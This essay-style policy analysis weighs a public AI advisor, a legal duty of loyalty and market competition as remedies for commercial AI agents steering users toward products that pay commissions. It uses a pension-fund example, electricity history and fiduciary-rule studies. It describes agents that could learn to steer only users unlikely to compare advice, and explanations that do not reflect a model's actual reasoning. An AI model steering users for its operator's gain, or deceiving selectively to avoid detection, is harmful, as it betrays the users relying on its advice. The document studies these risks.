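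Poorer users would benefit even if commercial agents didn't change. People who can't afford an ad-free subscription get the version of an assistant most exposed to commercial pressure. A free public advisor would give them a service without that pressure. This is the most dependable benefit because it requires only that the service be good and that people use it.

### The yardstick in electricity

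Supporters of public options borrowed the word "yardstick" from a fight over electricity prices. In *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities*, Roosevelt (1932), then governor of New York and running for president, complained that power companies had often secured the selection of the commissioners who regulated them. He thought any community unhappy with its power company should be able to vote to set up its own, though he didn't want government to operate every utility. In most cases, he thought, the option alone would guarantee low rates. He compared it to a "birch rod" in the cupboard, for use when scolding failed. Four large federal power projects would serve as "a national yardstick to prevent extortion against the public".

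Roosevelt's yardstick combined a comparison with a threat, and the threat could work before anyone built a public power plant. A government that already runs a chatbot for public services could make a similar threat by announcing that it might start recommending pension funds.

The historical evidence is fairly encouraging. Emmons (1997) studied utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people in 1930 and 1942, and found that regulation, public ownership and competition all lowered prices. *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition* (Emmons 1993) concluded that Roosevelt's approach had done better than the usual regulation of monopolies. In *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, Kitchens and Jaworski (2016) used data on more than 15,000 markets and found that public and private prices for typical household use differed slightly in 1935 and negligibly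 in 1940. They suggest that the threat of a public takeover kept private prices down, while elections and the growth of private companies limited what public utilities could charge.

A small gap could mean that the threat worked or that ownership made no difference. A successful public advisor would create the same ambiguity. If commercial agents improved until their advice matched the public advisor's, critics could call the public service a waste of money because its advice was no better.

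Economists later gave the idea a more exact form. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, asked how a regulator can get a local monopoly to cut its costs. If the regulator sets the price according to the company's own costs, the company gains nothing by reducing them. Shleifer's solution was to base the price on the costs of identical companies elsewhere:

price for one company = average unit cost of all the others

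Suppose five power companies each spend 10 cents to supply a kilowatt-hour, and each company's price is set at the average cost of the other four. If one company gets its cost down to 8 cents, its price stays at 10 cents and it keeps the 2 cents. The price for each of the others falls to (8 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 9.5 cents, so they lose half a cent on every kilowatt-hour until they catch up. Once all five have reached 8 cents, customers pay 8 cents. Each company keeps whatever it saves, so it has a reason to go on investing in savings until another dollar spent would save less than a dollar.

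The companies don't have to be identical if the regulator can observe how they differ and adjust for it. Shleifer noted that Medicare already paid hospitals in a similar way, by type of case. But Sobel (1999) showed in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* that the method may discourage investment that would make efficient operation possible.

Shleifer's model has no public company, and customers never switch. The regulator disciplines companies through the formula that sets their earnings. No regulator sets what an AI agent's operator earns, so a company whose agent gives worse advice than the public one doesn't automatically lose anything. A government could attach fines to the comparison, but it would need a good measure of advice. Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation* recommends broad measures, such as cost per kilowatt-hour, over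 narrow ones, such as spending on line maintenance, because broad measures let companies decide how to improve. The total cost of an agent's picks would be a broad measure, but it would be harder to compare than cost per kilowatt-hour because people need different insurance policies.

Roosevelt's version fits advice better, though it was also disputed. According to Time, private power companies found that the government was holding down the original cost on which it based its yardstick rates. A tax-funded advisor would invite the same complaint about price, because offering it for free wouldn't prove that a $20 subscription is too expensive. But its recommendations could still be a fair yardstick for those of other advisors.

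Political resistance might also be stronger now. Welton points out in *Yardsticking It to the Man, Then and Now* that private companies had little to lose from the New Deal's rural electrification because it went to places they had declined to serve. A public advisor would try to attract people who already use commercial assistants, which would threaten the operators' existing business. But appliance makers supported the New Deal's effort because they wanted households to have cheap power, and sellers with low prices and small advertising budgets, such as Fund A, might support a public advisor.

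The most important difference is who makes the choice. Communities choose public power together, as Alstott and Sitaraman note, whereas people choose most other public options one by one. A vote for public power could help every household in town, including those that never looked at their bills. Power companies also generally charged households by a common tariff, so they couldn't reserve low rates for the residents most likely to vote them out, whereas an AI agent deals with each user separately.

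### How many users have to compare

A simple model shows how much protection the comparing users provide for everyone else. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Each user is worth m dollars a year to the agent's operator, and steering adds c dollars. A share a of users compare the agent's recommendations with the public advisor's and leave if the agent has steered them. An operator that steers everyone keeps the remaining 1 − a of its users and earns m + c from each. Steering therefore pays when

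(1 − a)(m + c) > m

or, rearranged, when a < c/(m + c).

If m is $10 and c is $40, the threshold is 40/50, or 80%, so steering would still pay if three quarters of users compared. If c is $5, the threshold falls to 5/15, or one third. The table shows the operator's yearly income from 1,000 users.

| Share who compare | No steering | Steering that adds $40 | Steering that adds $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
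| 20% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $25,000 | $7,500 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1,500 |

In the pension example, c is $300. For a free user worth $10 a year, the threshold is 300/310, or about 97%, which no public service could reach. For a subscriber who pays $240 a year, it is 300/540, or about 56%. A public advisor would therefore discipline subscription agents more easily than free ones, even though free agents serve the people who can least afford a bad recommendation. The threshold is lower if the operator counts revenue from future years, because it collects the commission once but can keep a satisfied user for years. If the free user would otherwise stay for ten years and bring in $100, the threshold drops to 75%.

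The formula also suggests that a public advisor would work better alongside limits on commissions. A cap that cut c from $40 to $5 would lower the share of users who need to compare from 80% to a third.

The calculation so far assumes that the public advisor is never wrong. If it catches steering only half the time, then having 50% of users compare has the same effect as having 25% compare with a perfect advisor, and even steering for $5 per user becomes profitable again. False alarms also weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose that half of all users compare, and that half of those leave an honest agent because the public advisor mistakenly disagrees with it. The honest operator keeps 750 of its 1,000 users and earns $7,500, the same as it would have earned by steering them for $5 each.

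### When the agent can tell who compares

The operator in this model has to treat all its users alike. If it can tell who compares, it can give those users honest advice and steer the rest. Its income is then

am + (1 − a)(m + c) = m + (1 − a)c

which is more than m unless every single user compares. Take the case where steering adds $5 and 90% of users compare. Steering everyone would bring in $1,500, but steering only the 100 users who never check brings in $10,500, slightly more than honesty. There is no longer any threshold to reach. The 900 careful users protect themselves and do nothing for the other 100.

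The operator can profit from steering even if it can only guess which users compare. Suppose that half of its 1,000 users mention fees in their questions. Of these 500, 80% compare, while only 20% of the other 500 do. Half of all users therefore compare, so steering everyone for an extra $5 each would earn less than honest advice. But the operator can give honest advice to the users who mention fees and earn $5,000 from them. It then steers the others, loses the 100 who compare, and earns $15 from each of the 400 who stay, or $6,000. Its total is $11,000, compared with $10,000 if it advised everyone honestly.

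An agent may have much better clues than a mention of fees. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to know their users "like a close friend", and several assistants already draw on past conversations. In the flight-booking test, models treated rich and poor users differently based on a few details about their lives. A company might not have to plan such discrimination. If it trained an agent to maximize revenue, recommendations that drove users away would reduce that revenue, so the agent could learn to steer only the users who stay. It could also learn which questions to steer on, since many people would get a second opinion on a mortgage but hardly anyone would on a toaster. This is a prediction, as nobody has yet shown that the major assistants steer users at all.

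Governments could make it harder for commercial agents to detect which users compare their recommendations with a public advisor's. The public advisor could check a recommendation on the user's own device, leaving no trace in the conversation with the commercial agent. If it came installed on every phone and checked all large purchases automatically, nearly all users might end up comparing. Testers could also pose as users who never check anything.

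Another option is to require an agent to give the same recommendation to everyone who states the same needs, as a counterpart to the common electricity tariff. But a good agent should tailor its advice, and two workers with the same question may need different funds because of something they told it months ago. To tell tailoring from steering, someone would have to see the agent's instructions and the operator's contracts with sellers. Even a state-run competitor can't demand those, so this remedy requires a law.

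## The case for a legal duty of loyalty instead

A duty of loyalty would be such a law. If a company earns nothing extra when the worker picks Fund B, it has no reason to steer anyone there, and it no longer matters whether its agent can tell which users seek a second opinion. On this view, the government should remove the conflict of interest, and a public advisor would be an expensive way to push companies toward conduct that a court could order.

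Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, base their case on agency law, the centuries-old rules for people who act on behalf of someone else, called the *principal*. A real estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller of a house, because one wants a low price and the other a high one. Under the same rules, an AI agent that books a vacation would have to look for the cheapest flight that suits the traveler, even if another airline had paid the agent's developer for a recommendation. Owens and Law also want stricter antitrust enforcement and privacy law, but they don't propose a public advisor.

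Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. This shows why a retailer would want its customers to have an assistant, though it doesn't prove that Sparky caused the extra spending, since people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it.

### What loyalty would require

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) distinguishes loyalty from helpfulness, which means following directions efficiently, and says all the benefits of a loyal agent's actions must go to the principal. An agent that quickly enrolls the worker in Fund B and collects $300 for its operator is helpful but disloyal.

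*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) takes four prohibitions from American agency law. An agent may not profit from a deal it makes for its principal, support the other side in that deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or someone else's. The $300 commission would break the first rule. Choosing ads based on people's conversations might be disloyal under the fourth, even if the ads never affected an answer.

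*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) turns similar principles into design rules for chatbots. A chatbot would have to act in the user's best interest, though honest mistakes wouldn't count as a breach. It couldn't pass on private information without the user's explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. It would have to disclose a conflict of interest whenever a reasonable person would consider the chatbot compromised. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the chatbot would have to disclose that to a user who asked about small-business loans. If a conflict were harmful enough, the chatbot could decline to answer and explain why.

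Disclosure is the weakest of these remedies. Many users overlook it, as the chatbot experiment showed. A worker who notices it may still not know what to do, since learning that B pays the operator doesn't reveal that A is $42,000 better.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) draws on a stricter tradition in which someone with a conflict of interest must eliminate it, neutralize it or stop acting. In the pension example, the operator could eliminate the conflict by refusing B's money, or neutralize it by giving the $300 to the worker, so that the operator's income no longer depended on the choice. Otherwise it would have to stop advising on pensions.

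Lange applies the duty to more than commissions. Developers often train assistants on measures of satisfaction or continued use, which Lange argues can also create a conflict with users. A company could therefore violate the duty without taking money from any seller. This broader duty protects users more but is much harder to define, since people often keep using a product because it serves them well.

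### Who would owe the duty

Courts can't usefully fine a language model. Kolt points out that penalties and bonuses influence human agents because people care about money, and that programming an AI agent to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that the law is meant to prevent. Erickson would address this by putting the duty of loyalty on the companies that design and deploy the agents.

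A commercial agent often involves several companies. A travel site may buy a model from one firm, write its own instructions and get its flight listings from another firm. Lange assigns the duty according to control. Whoever sets the model's training goals owes users loyalty in setting them, and companies that share control share the duties. So if the travel site wrote the instruction to favor sponsors, it would be liable for that instruction. Lange leaves open who, if anyone, owes the duty when people run an openly released model on their own computers.

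The law would also have to define which agents count as advisors. In Lange's account, a company takes on the duty when it undertakes to act for the user and the user reasonably relies on that. The product's design can amount to such an undertaking, and a disclaimer in the terms of service may not cancel it. The case for a duty is stronger if the assistant handles sensitive advice, invites personal disclosures and is meant for repeated use. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months would qualify. A booking agent that a traveler uses once is less clearly an advisor, though it can overcharge the traveler just as much.

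A company's directors also answer to its shareholders, who may want the commission. Kolt cites the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who argued in 2019 that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties is close to a contradiction. Law firms seek profits too, but they earn them mainly from the clients they serve. This suggests the duty would fit subscription agents fairly easily, while operators that depend on money from sellers might have to change their business model.

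### Proving a breach

The most common objection is that nobody can enforce the duty because nobody can fully explain why a model chose Fund B. Kolt adds that AI agents work too fast and on too large a scale for people to check everything they do. Other AI systems could check them, but those can fail too.

Owens and Law reply that a company that can't ensure its agents act in good faith has made "a case against deployment rather than against regulation". This rightly puts the burden on the firm that built the agent and profits from it. But taken literally, the reply would forbid almost every current assistant. Models have brand preferences that nobody paid for, and in the flight-booking test even an instruction to serve only the customer didn't work reliably. A workable law would have to treat these failures differently from paid favoritism. Fiduciary law already has a separate duty of care,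 under which a company could be liable for failing to test its agent.

The objection is weaker than it looks when the favoritism is paid for. If the law forbids the operator to take money from Fund B, the evidence of a breach is in a contract and a bank account, and a court can find it without knowing how the model works. Lange notes that a fiduciary can breach the duty even when the user suffers no harm. A regulator could therefore act against the payment without proving that it changed any worker's pension.

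Opacity is a bigger problem when there is no payment to find, as when a company trains its agent to prefer the company's own products. A regulator could then have the operator rerun the same questions with and without the suspected influence. Kolt also discusses a presumption of disloyalty, under which the agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. The worker would not have to prove what happened inside the company, but models can produce persuasive explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer.

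The penalty has to be large enough to make up for the breaches that nobody catches. Suppose an operator earns $300 each time it steers a worker to Fund B and there is a 5% chance that it will have to pay for doing so. Steering stops being profitable when

0.05 × penalty > $300

or when the penalty exceeds $6,000 per worker. If the chance of paying rises to 50%, a penalty of just over $600 is enough. In one respect AI agents should be easier to police than human advisers. A bank with a thousand advisers has a thousand sets of private meetings to investigate, whereas a single line in a system prompt may affect every customer and serve as evidence in all their cases.

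Engineers could also build some of the protection into the software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would use agency law as a list of harms to prevent instead of applying it directly to programs. They argue that the interfaces that connect an agent to shops and banks can limit what it can do, sometimes more reliably than the law restrains a person. But an interface that caps spending at $700 doesn't ensure that the agent chooses the best flight below that price. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of the duties on loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include these duties when training models. That would help prevent accidental disloyalty, but it would do less to stop an operator that wants a disloyal agent, since the operator decides what the model learns and which instructions it gets.

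### Loyalty at other people's expense

Kolt's deeper objection is that "single-minded loyalty" to one user is the wrong goal. An agent that serves only its user may harm everyone else. One that runs an online shop could discriminate unfairly on price or buy goods that damage the environment. Users' interests can also conflict with each other, and an operator can't ask millions of people to consent to every compromise. Kolt would rather have agents promote a wider range of interests, and leaves open whether these include some of their developer's commercial interests.

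The objection matters less for advice on what to buy. If the worker pays 0.2% a year instead of 1%, nobody outside the transaction has much ground to object. There are exceptions, such as an agent that lies on an insurance application to get its user a lower premium. *AI Agents and the Law* covers that case, because it would require loyalty except where following the user's wishes would break the law. Conflicts between users are harder to resolve. If a thousand people ask the same agent for the last cheap seat on a flight, it can't get the seat for all of them. Kolt mentions that trustees with several beneficiaries must treat them impartially, and an agent could follow a similar rule.

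A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would forbid operators to profit from steering, but would not require their agents to get each user the best possible deal regardless of the harm to others. Kolt's argument is a good reason to draft the duty this way, but it doesn't justify an agent that serves Fund B.

### When human advisers came under the duty

Financial advice is the best test of whether such a duty works, because American law has long imposed it on some advisers and not others. Much of the research concerns annuities, retirement products in which savings usually grow for years before paying out an income. A variable annuity invests the saver's money in funds, often with several layers of fees.

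*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied variable annuity sales before and after the Labor Department proposed in 2016 to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling more expensive annuities, and sales were four times as sensitive to the brokers' interests as to the investors'. After the proposal, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%.

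That is a large effect, especially for a rule that a federal appeals court struck down in 2018. Firms seem to have started changing what they sold before they knew whether the rule would last. But comparing sales before and after a national proposal can't fully separate the rule's effect from other market changes at the time.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares advisers working at the same time under different legal duties. Federal law exempted brokers from the fiduciary duty because they had once mainly taken orders, and the exemption remained after they began giving advice. They had to recommend a suitable product, but they could choose the suitable product that paid a higher commission. But courts in some states ruled that brokers there were fiduciaries. Dual registrants, who are registered both as brokers and as investment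 advisers, owed the federal duty everywhere.

Bhattacharya and colleagues compared counties on opposite sides of state borders where the brokers' duty changed. They had records of 22,472 annuity contracts that one large company sold in these counties between 2013 and 2015. Brokers and dual registrants could recommend the same annuities with the same fees, so differences in the results reflect which products people bought. The calculation subtracts the change among dual registrants, whose duty was the same on both sides, from the change among brokers:

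effect of the duty = change for brokers − change for dual registrants

Risk-adjusted annual returns were 0.20 percentage points higher for brokers' clients on the side with the duty and 0.06 points lower for dual registrants' clients there. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 0.25 points, or roughly $300 a year on the average broker's contract of about $119,000. The standard error is 0.11 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a point.

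In an earlier version of the study, with data from 2008 onward, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the duty reduced variable annuities' share of brokers' annuity sales by about 9 percentage points, from roughly three quarters. Brokers instead sold more fixed indexed annuities, which follow a stock index and protect savers from losses. The variable annuities they still sold had lower fees and a wider choice of investments.

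The duty also reduced the number of brokerage firms by 16%, with local firms the most affected. Bhattacharya and colleagues looked at the whole range of advice and found evidence that the duty led to better advice than was offered before. Opponents of fiduciary rules say that the rules merely add costs, and that advice looks better only because some firms leave. If that were true, some existing advice would have disappeared with those firms, but no better advice would have appeared. In the researchers' model, firms that face a higher cost only for bad advice usually improve it, and most closures come from general costs such as compliance. The model also predicts that stricter duties would keep improving advice while driving out more firms.

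Most of the clients probably didn't know any of this was happening. Surveys suggest that people can't tell which type of adviser they are seeing, and many assume that all advisers are fiduciaries. The duty can still protect them because a client who loses money can complain first and learn about the adviser's obligations later, whereas a public advisor can't help people who have never heard of it.

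### Britain's ban on commissions

At the end of 2012, Britain's financial regulator banned commissions on new investment advice to individuals, under a reform called the Retail Distribution Review. Advisers had to agree a fee with the client instead. The ban covered pensions and investments but not mortgages. The regulator also raised the qualifications advisers needed at the same time.

A 2014 review for the Financial Conduct Authority found that, as supporters had hoped, advisers were selling fewer of the products that had paid high commissions before the ban. But clients now saw what advice cost, and many advisers concentrated on the wealthy. The Financial Advice Market Review, published by the Authority and the Treasury in 2016, found that advice was often not cost-effective for people with small sums. The share of firms that asked new clients for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000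 had more than doubled between 2013 and 2015. When the Authority evaluated the reforms again in 2020, fewer than one adult in ten had taken regulated financial advice in the previous year.

The ban wasn't the only cause, since better-qualified advisers cost more and firms worried about liability for advice they had given years earlier. Still, the British experience shows that a commission can also pay for advice that people wouldn't pay for directly. *The Market for Conflicted Advice* (Chang and Szydlowski, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model in which advisers compete for customers by providing information. In the model, banning conflicted fees improves the information but leaves customers no better off overall.

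An AI agent should be less vulnerable to this problem. A human adviser may spend hours on a client with £5,000 to invest, so a fair fee would look absurdly large beside the investment, whereas an agent can answer the same client for very little. Judging by ChatGPT's small ad revenue per user, free assistants also do not so far depend on earning much from each user. A ban on commissions would therefore probably not end free advice from AI. It might end some ambitious free services, such as an agent that spends an hour comparing insurance policies in the hope of a commission. Those are the services poorer users would most need replaced, and a publicly funded advisor could replace them.

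### Whether loyal advisers improve the others

A duty of loyalty can improve advice in two ways. Advisers bound by it may treat their own clients better, and their competitors may then have to improve as well. A law that covers every operator can work through the first effect alone, but a public advisor can help people who stay with commercial agents only if those agents improve in response.

Almost all the evidence is about the direct effect. Egan and colleagues measured sales across a market where the proposed rule would have applied to brokers generally, so their 52% figure combines everything that changed. Britain banned commissions for all investment advisers at once, so there was no comparison group of British advisers still taking commissions on new business.

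Bhattacharya and colleagues also estimated how competing advisers, the dual registrants, responded when nearby brokers became fiduciaries. The change was −0.06 points with a standard error of 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. But dual registrants already owed the duty and had less room to improve. The result therefore doesn't show whether a loyal adviser puts pressure on a disloyal one, which is the effect a public advisor would need to have.

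In the same data, about four fifths of the advisers in the border counties were dual registrants, so brokers without the duty were already competing with a large majority of advisers who had it. Yet brokers sold better products where the law bound them too, which is indirect evidence that competition from fiduciaries hadn't brought about all the improvement that the law could. One reason may be that clients couldn't tell the two groups apart. A well-known public advisor wouldn't have that problem.

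Another reason may be that the fiduciaries weren't obviously better. Where brokers had no duty, the annuities they sold had returns 0.19 points higher than those dual registrants sold after adjusting for risk, but 0.32 points lower before adjusting. These results show that an adviser can owe a strict duty and still sell mediocre products, especially when commissions remain legal, as they did for both groups. They don't show that the duty makes advice worse, because the two groups work for different firms and may attract different clients.

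A cleaner test would be to track whether advisers without a fiduciary duty give better advice when more fiduciaries open nearby. For AI agents, a government could impose the duty on only some operators at first and measure how the answers from other operators' agents change.

### American law in 2026

The Labor Department tried again to extend the duty in 2024. Its new rule would have covered one-time advice to move savings out of a 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). Workers often have the most money at stake when they make this move. Two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule before it took effect, according to Proskauer's *What's Old Is New Again*, and the department later dropped its appeal.

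On March 18, 2026, the US Department of Labor (2026) formally removed the rule and said it had no current plans to replace it. The official in charge said the rule had wrongly imposed fiduciary status on brokers and insurance agents who had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with the saver. A five-part test from 1975 applies again, which requires, among other things, that the adviser give advice regularly and that both sides expect it to be a primary basis for the saver's decisions. *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026) describes another rule, which the department proposed in November, on how the people who run retirement plans may choose investments. That proposal doesn't widen the definition of an adviser.

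The old test would fit AI agents badly. A worker who asks an agent one question about moving a pension isn't getting regular advice, even if the answer determines where $50,000 is invested for thirty years. Someone who discusses money with the same assistant every week has a better claim, but the company could still argue that it never agreed that its advice would be the main basis for the decision.

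AI agents have no general duty of loyalty. Erickson writes that fiduciary duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. Owens and Law say that regulators can already use laws against unfair practices and undisclosed endorsements. Those laws could apply to an agent that hides Fund B's payment, but they are less useful against one that mentions the payment in small print and recommends B anyway.

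The history of the adviser rules also suggests that a duty would be hard to pass and that courts could easily overturn it. Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) describes more than a decade of attempted rules and court challenges over one-time advice alone. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that consumer and industry groups have spent millions lobbying on the issue. Courts threw out both the 2016 and the 2024 rules. An act of Congress would be harder to overturn than a department's rule, but it would have to pass over the opposition of companies that earn money from sellers.

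## The case for leaving AI advice to private competition

Skeptics of public provision can argue that the market already sells much of what a public AI advisor would offer. Some companies turn down sellers' money without any law requiring it. Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude, and OpenAI shows none to people who pay at least $20 a month for ChatGPT. If the worker suspects that one agent has a stake in Fund B, they can switch to another within a minute.

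### Whether government can keep up

Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, believes a public model would arrive too late and cost too much. Government would have to bid for processors and engineers against the best-financed companies in history. It would also choose data center sites to suit voters, donors and powerful legislators.

A public AI advisor could struggle to hire and keep skilled staff. Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before joining the AI infrastructure business, discusses this problem in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), his response to a Vanderbilt paper proposing that the American government build its own AI, from chips to applications. Matching private salaries would mean paying some specialists more than the president, and Lockwood doubts that money alone would keep them in a slow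 bureaucracy. Flat pay scales might keep a public advisor's staff honest, but they could also drive away the best of them. Lockwood adds that a public data center could stand idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget.

These are good reasons for a government not to train its own frontier model, but they matter much less for an advisor that runs on a bought one. Nighohossian says government "absolutely should use AI tools", and Lockwood favors partnerships with industry like those behind the national laboratories. A public advisor could switch to a better model whenever a supplier released one. Much of the work of comparing Fund A with Fund B is looking up the fees and doing the same arithmetic on each. That resembles handling data and running programs under well-defined rules, which Nighohossian thinks government does fairly well. The service would still need capable staff to build and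 test it, though far fewer than an AI laboratory needs.

### How a free public service could hurt loyal companies

A subsidized public advisor might drive out the private agents that take no money from sellers and leave the ones that do. Suppose 900 people use a free agent that earns money from sellers, and 100 pay $240 a year for an independent agent that doesn't. The independent company takes in $24,000 and has costs of $18,000. A free public advisor then opens. It appeals most to people who worry about conflicts of interest, and many of them already pay to avoid one. If 40 subscribers leave, the independent company's income drops to $14,400, which is less than its costs, and it closes. The seller-funded company might lose only 20 of its 900 users. If the public advisor later got worse, its users would have no independent private agent to return to.

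Nighohossian doesn't make this argument, and Lockwood sees "zero threat" of public AI crowding out private AI, because he expects the public version to compete poorly. The two objections are in tension, since a public advisor that nobody wants to use can't bankrupt private competitors.

Free public advice on pensions and insurance would do little harm to large AI companies, because people subscribe to Claude or ChatGPT for coding, writing and much else and would rarely cancel. It would be a greater threat to a startup that sold only independent pension advice. A government could reduce the harm by hiring such startups to run parts of its service.

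In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) raise a related worry about government shareholdings in AI companies. They expect startups to hire lobbyists and court officials once political favor matters as much as a good product. A public advisor wouldn't give the government shares to protect, but if the agency running it also wrote rules for private services, companies could still suspect the agency of favoring its own.

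### Competition among assistants

The AI market has been more fluid than many regulators expected. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* (2026), a paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), argues that AI may not repeat the history of search engines and social networks. A social network becomes more useful as a person's friends join, but a chatbot doesn't gain much from having more users. New companies also keep raising money, and the older technology giants haven't turned their data into a decisive lead. The paper concerns antitrust law, but its evidence is also relevant to public provision.

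ChatGPT's share of the world's chatbot traffic fell from about 86% in the year to March 2025 to roughly 65% in January 2026. ICLE also points to Meta, which built its assistant into WhatsApp but still had less than 1% of the traffic. The Meta example may make the competition argument look stronger than it is, since traffic figures can miss questions that people ask inside WhatsApp.

The mobile app market looks more concentrated. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, describes a study of app use from May 2023 to December 2025. ChatGPT had about 79% of the market, Gemini 12% and Claude under 1%. Claude earned more than 40 times as much per user as Gemini, so a company can do well with a small group of paying customers. The researchers also found that each major model launch coincided with growth in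 the whole market.

None of these figures shows that users reward loyalty. The app data end before ChatGPT began showing ads. ChatGPT lost traffic share largely as Gemini grew, and Gemini belongs to Google, which makes most of its money from advertising.

People can switch AI assistants in large numbers when they have a reason. In late February 2026, millions moved toward Claude after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, according to Daniel McCarthy, one of the Smith School researchers. But OpenAI's active user count stayed roughly flat while Anthropic's rose sharply. Some people may have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT, or new users may have replaced those who left. The study does not report how many people use several assistants.

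Using several agents would help the worker, because a second commercial agent can check the first much as a public advisor would. The check fails if Fund B pays both. If workers each consulted two agents at random and B had deals with half of all agents, about a quarter of workers would consult two that B was paying. If B had deals with 80% of agents, about 64% would. These workers might take their agents' agreement as confirmation that B was the better fund. A seller willing to spend $300 per customer has good reason to sign up as many agents as it can.

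Competing AI agents also need access to the sites and apps where people shop and talk. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised automated activity as human browsing. Meta barred general-purpose assistants from its WhatsApp service for businesses, and Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend the ban. ICLE warns against intervening too early, but an agent loyal to its user can't exert competitive pressure if it can't reach users or shops.

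The paper argues that even an unsuccessful entrant can discipline established companies that fear losing customers. This would also apply to a public entrant.

### What companies have promised about ads

Anthropic has made the broadest promise. In *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), it ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers and product placements users didn't ask for. It gave the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would push the company to maximize the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation might be short.

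Anthropic then used its promise to keep ads out of Claude to win customers. Its Super Bowl campaign carried the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). This helps the skeptics' case because it shows that at least one company expected to gain from being loyal to its users, and because such a public promise would be embarrassing to break.

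The pledge was still on Anthropic's website in October, but it has gaps. The company says it will explain its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach". It also plans to let Claude handle purchases from start to finish. It says users rather than advertisers should initiate these purchases, but the pledge doesn't mention commissions, so an agent could show no ads and still earn $300 when the worker chose Fund B.

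OpenAI's position on advertising has moved further. Altman once called advertising a potential "last resort", according to Fastline Marketing Group's *A factual, non-commercial guide for marketers and business owners* (2026). Besides promising to keep ads out of the answers, OpenAI said in February that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and wouldn't place ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The ad test has since spread far beyond the United States, and in October *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported a format that appears while users wait for a reply.

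Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* describes plans to let advertisers pay per action, such as a purchase, rather than per view or click. For Fund B, paying per purchase would be close to paying the $300 commission. OpenAI could charge this way and still keep its promise about answers, but breaking the promise would become more profitable.

Google made a narrower statement in December 2025, when its head of advertising, Dan Taylor, denied a report about ads in the Gemini app and said there were "no current plans" for them, according to PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout*. By April another executive was open to the idea. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind is now hiring a director to build such ads, which would use clues from several messages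 to work out what a person might buy. After journalists asked about the listing, Google replaced "Ads" in the job title with "Monetization" but didn't change the description. It hasn't announced a launch date for the ads.

Neither Altman nor Taylor had promised never to show ads. But a user who chose an assistant because of what they said would have had to choose again within a year or two. Anthropic's warning that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" fits ChatGPT's first eight months of ads well. Anthropic could face the same pressure if subscriptions stopped covering its costs.

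### Whether users can recognize loyal advice

Competition rewards companies that are loyal to their users only if users can identify them. A slanted answer is harder to spot than an ad because it looks much like an honest one. Anthropic says that when ads influence a model's responses, users may struggle to tell whether a recommendation has a commercial motive. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, only about half of the participants noticed a written disclosure.

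OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This could mean that the ads do no harm, or that users don't punish companies for taking sellers' money. Either way, it gives little support to the idea that users will leave over advertising. When users moved toward Claude in February, they did so after a widely reported Pentagon deal, which they could judge without evaluating any advice.

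Users seem to act on what AI recommends. ICLE cites an experiment by Amit Zac and Michal Gal in which AI recommenders measurably influenced what people bought. People can learn from a bad purchase when headphones break or a hotel has thin walls, but pension advice is what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after they have used it.

Suppose the worker follows a steered agent's advice and watches Fund B's returns. Share prices make those returns vary from year to year, with a standard deviation of, say, 15 percentage points. After n years, the standard error of the average return is 15/√n points. Even if the worker knew what a cheap fund should earn on average, B's extra fee of 0.8 points would stand out from chance only when

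2 × 15/√n = 0.8

which gives n ≈ 1,400 years. Comparing B with A would reveal the difference much sooner, since they hold much the same shares. But a worker who knew to make that comparison would hardly need the agent.

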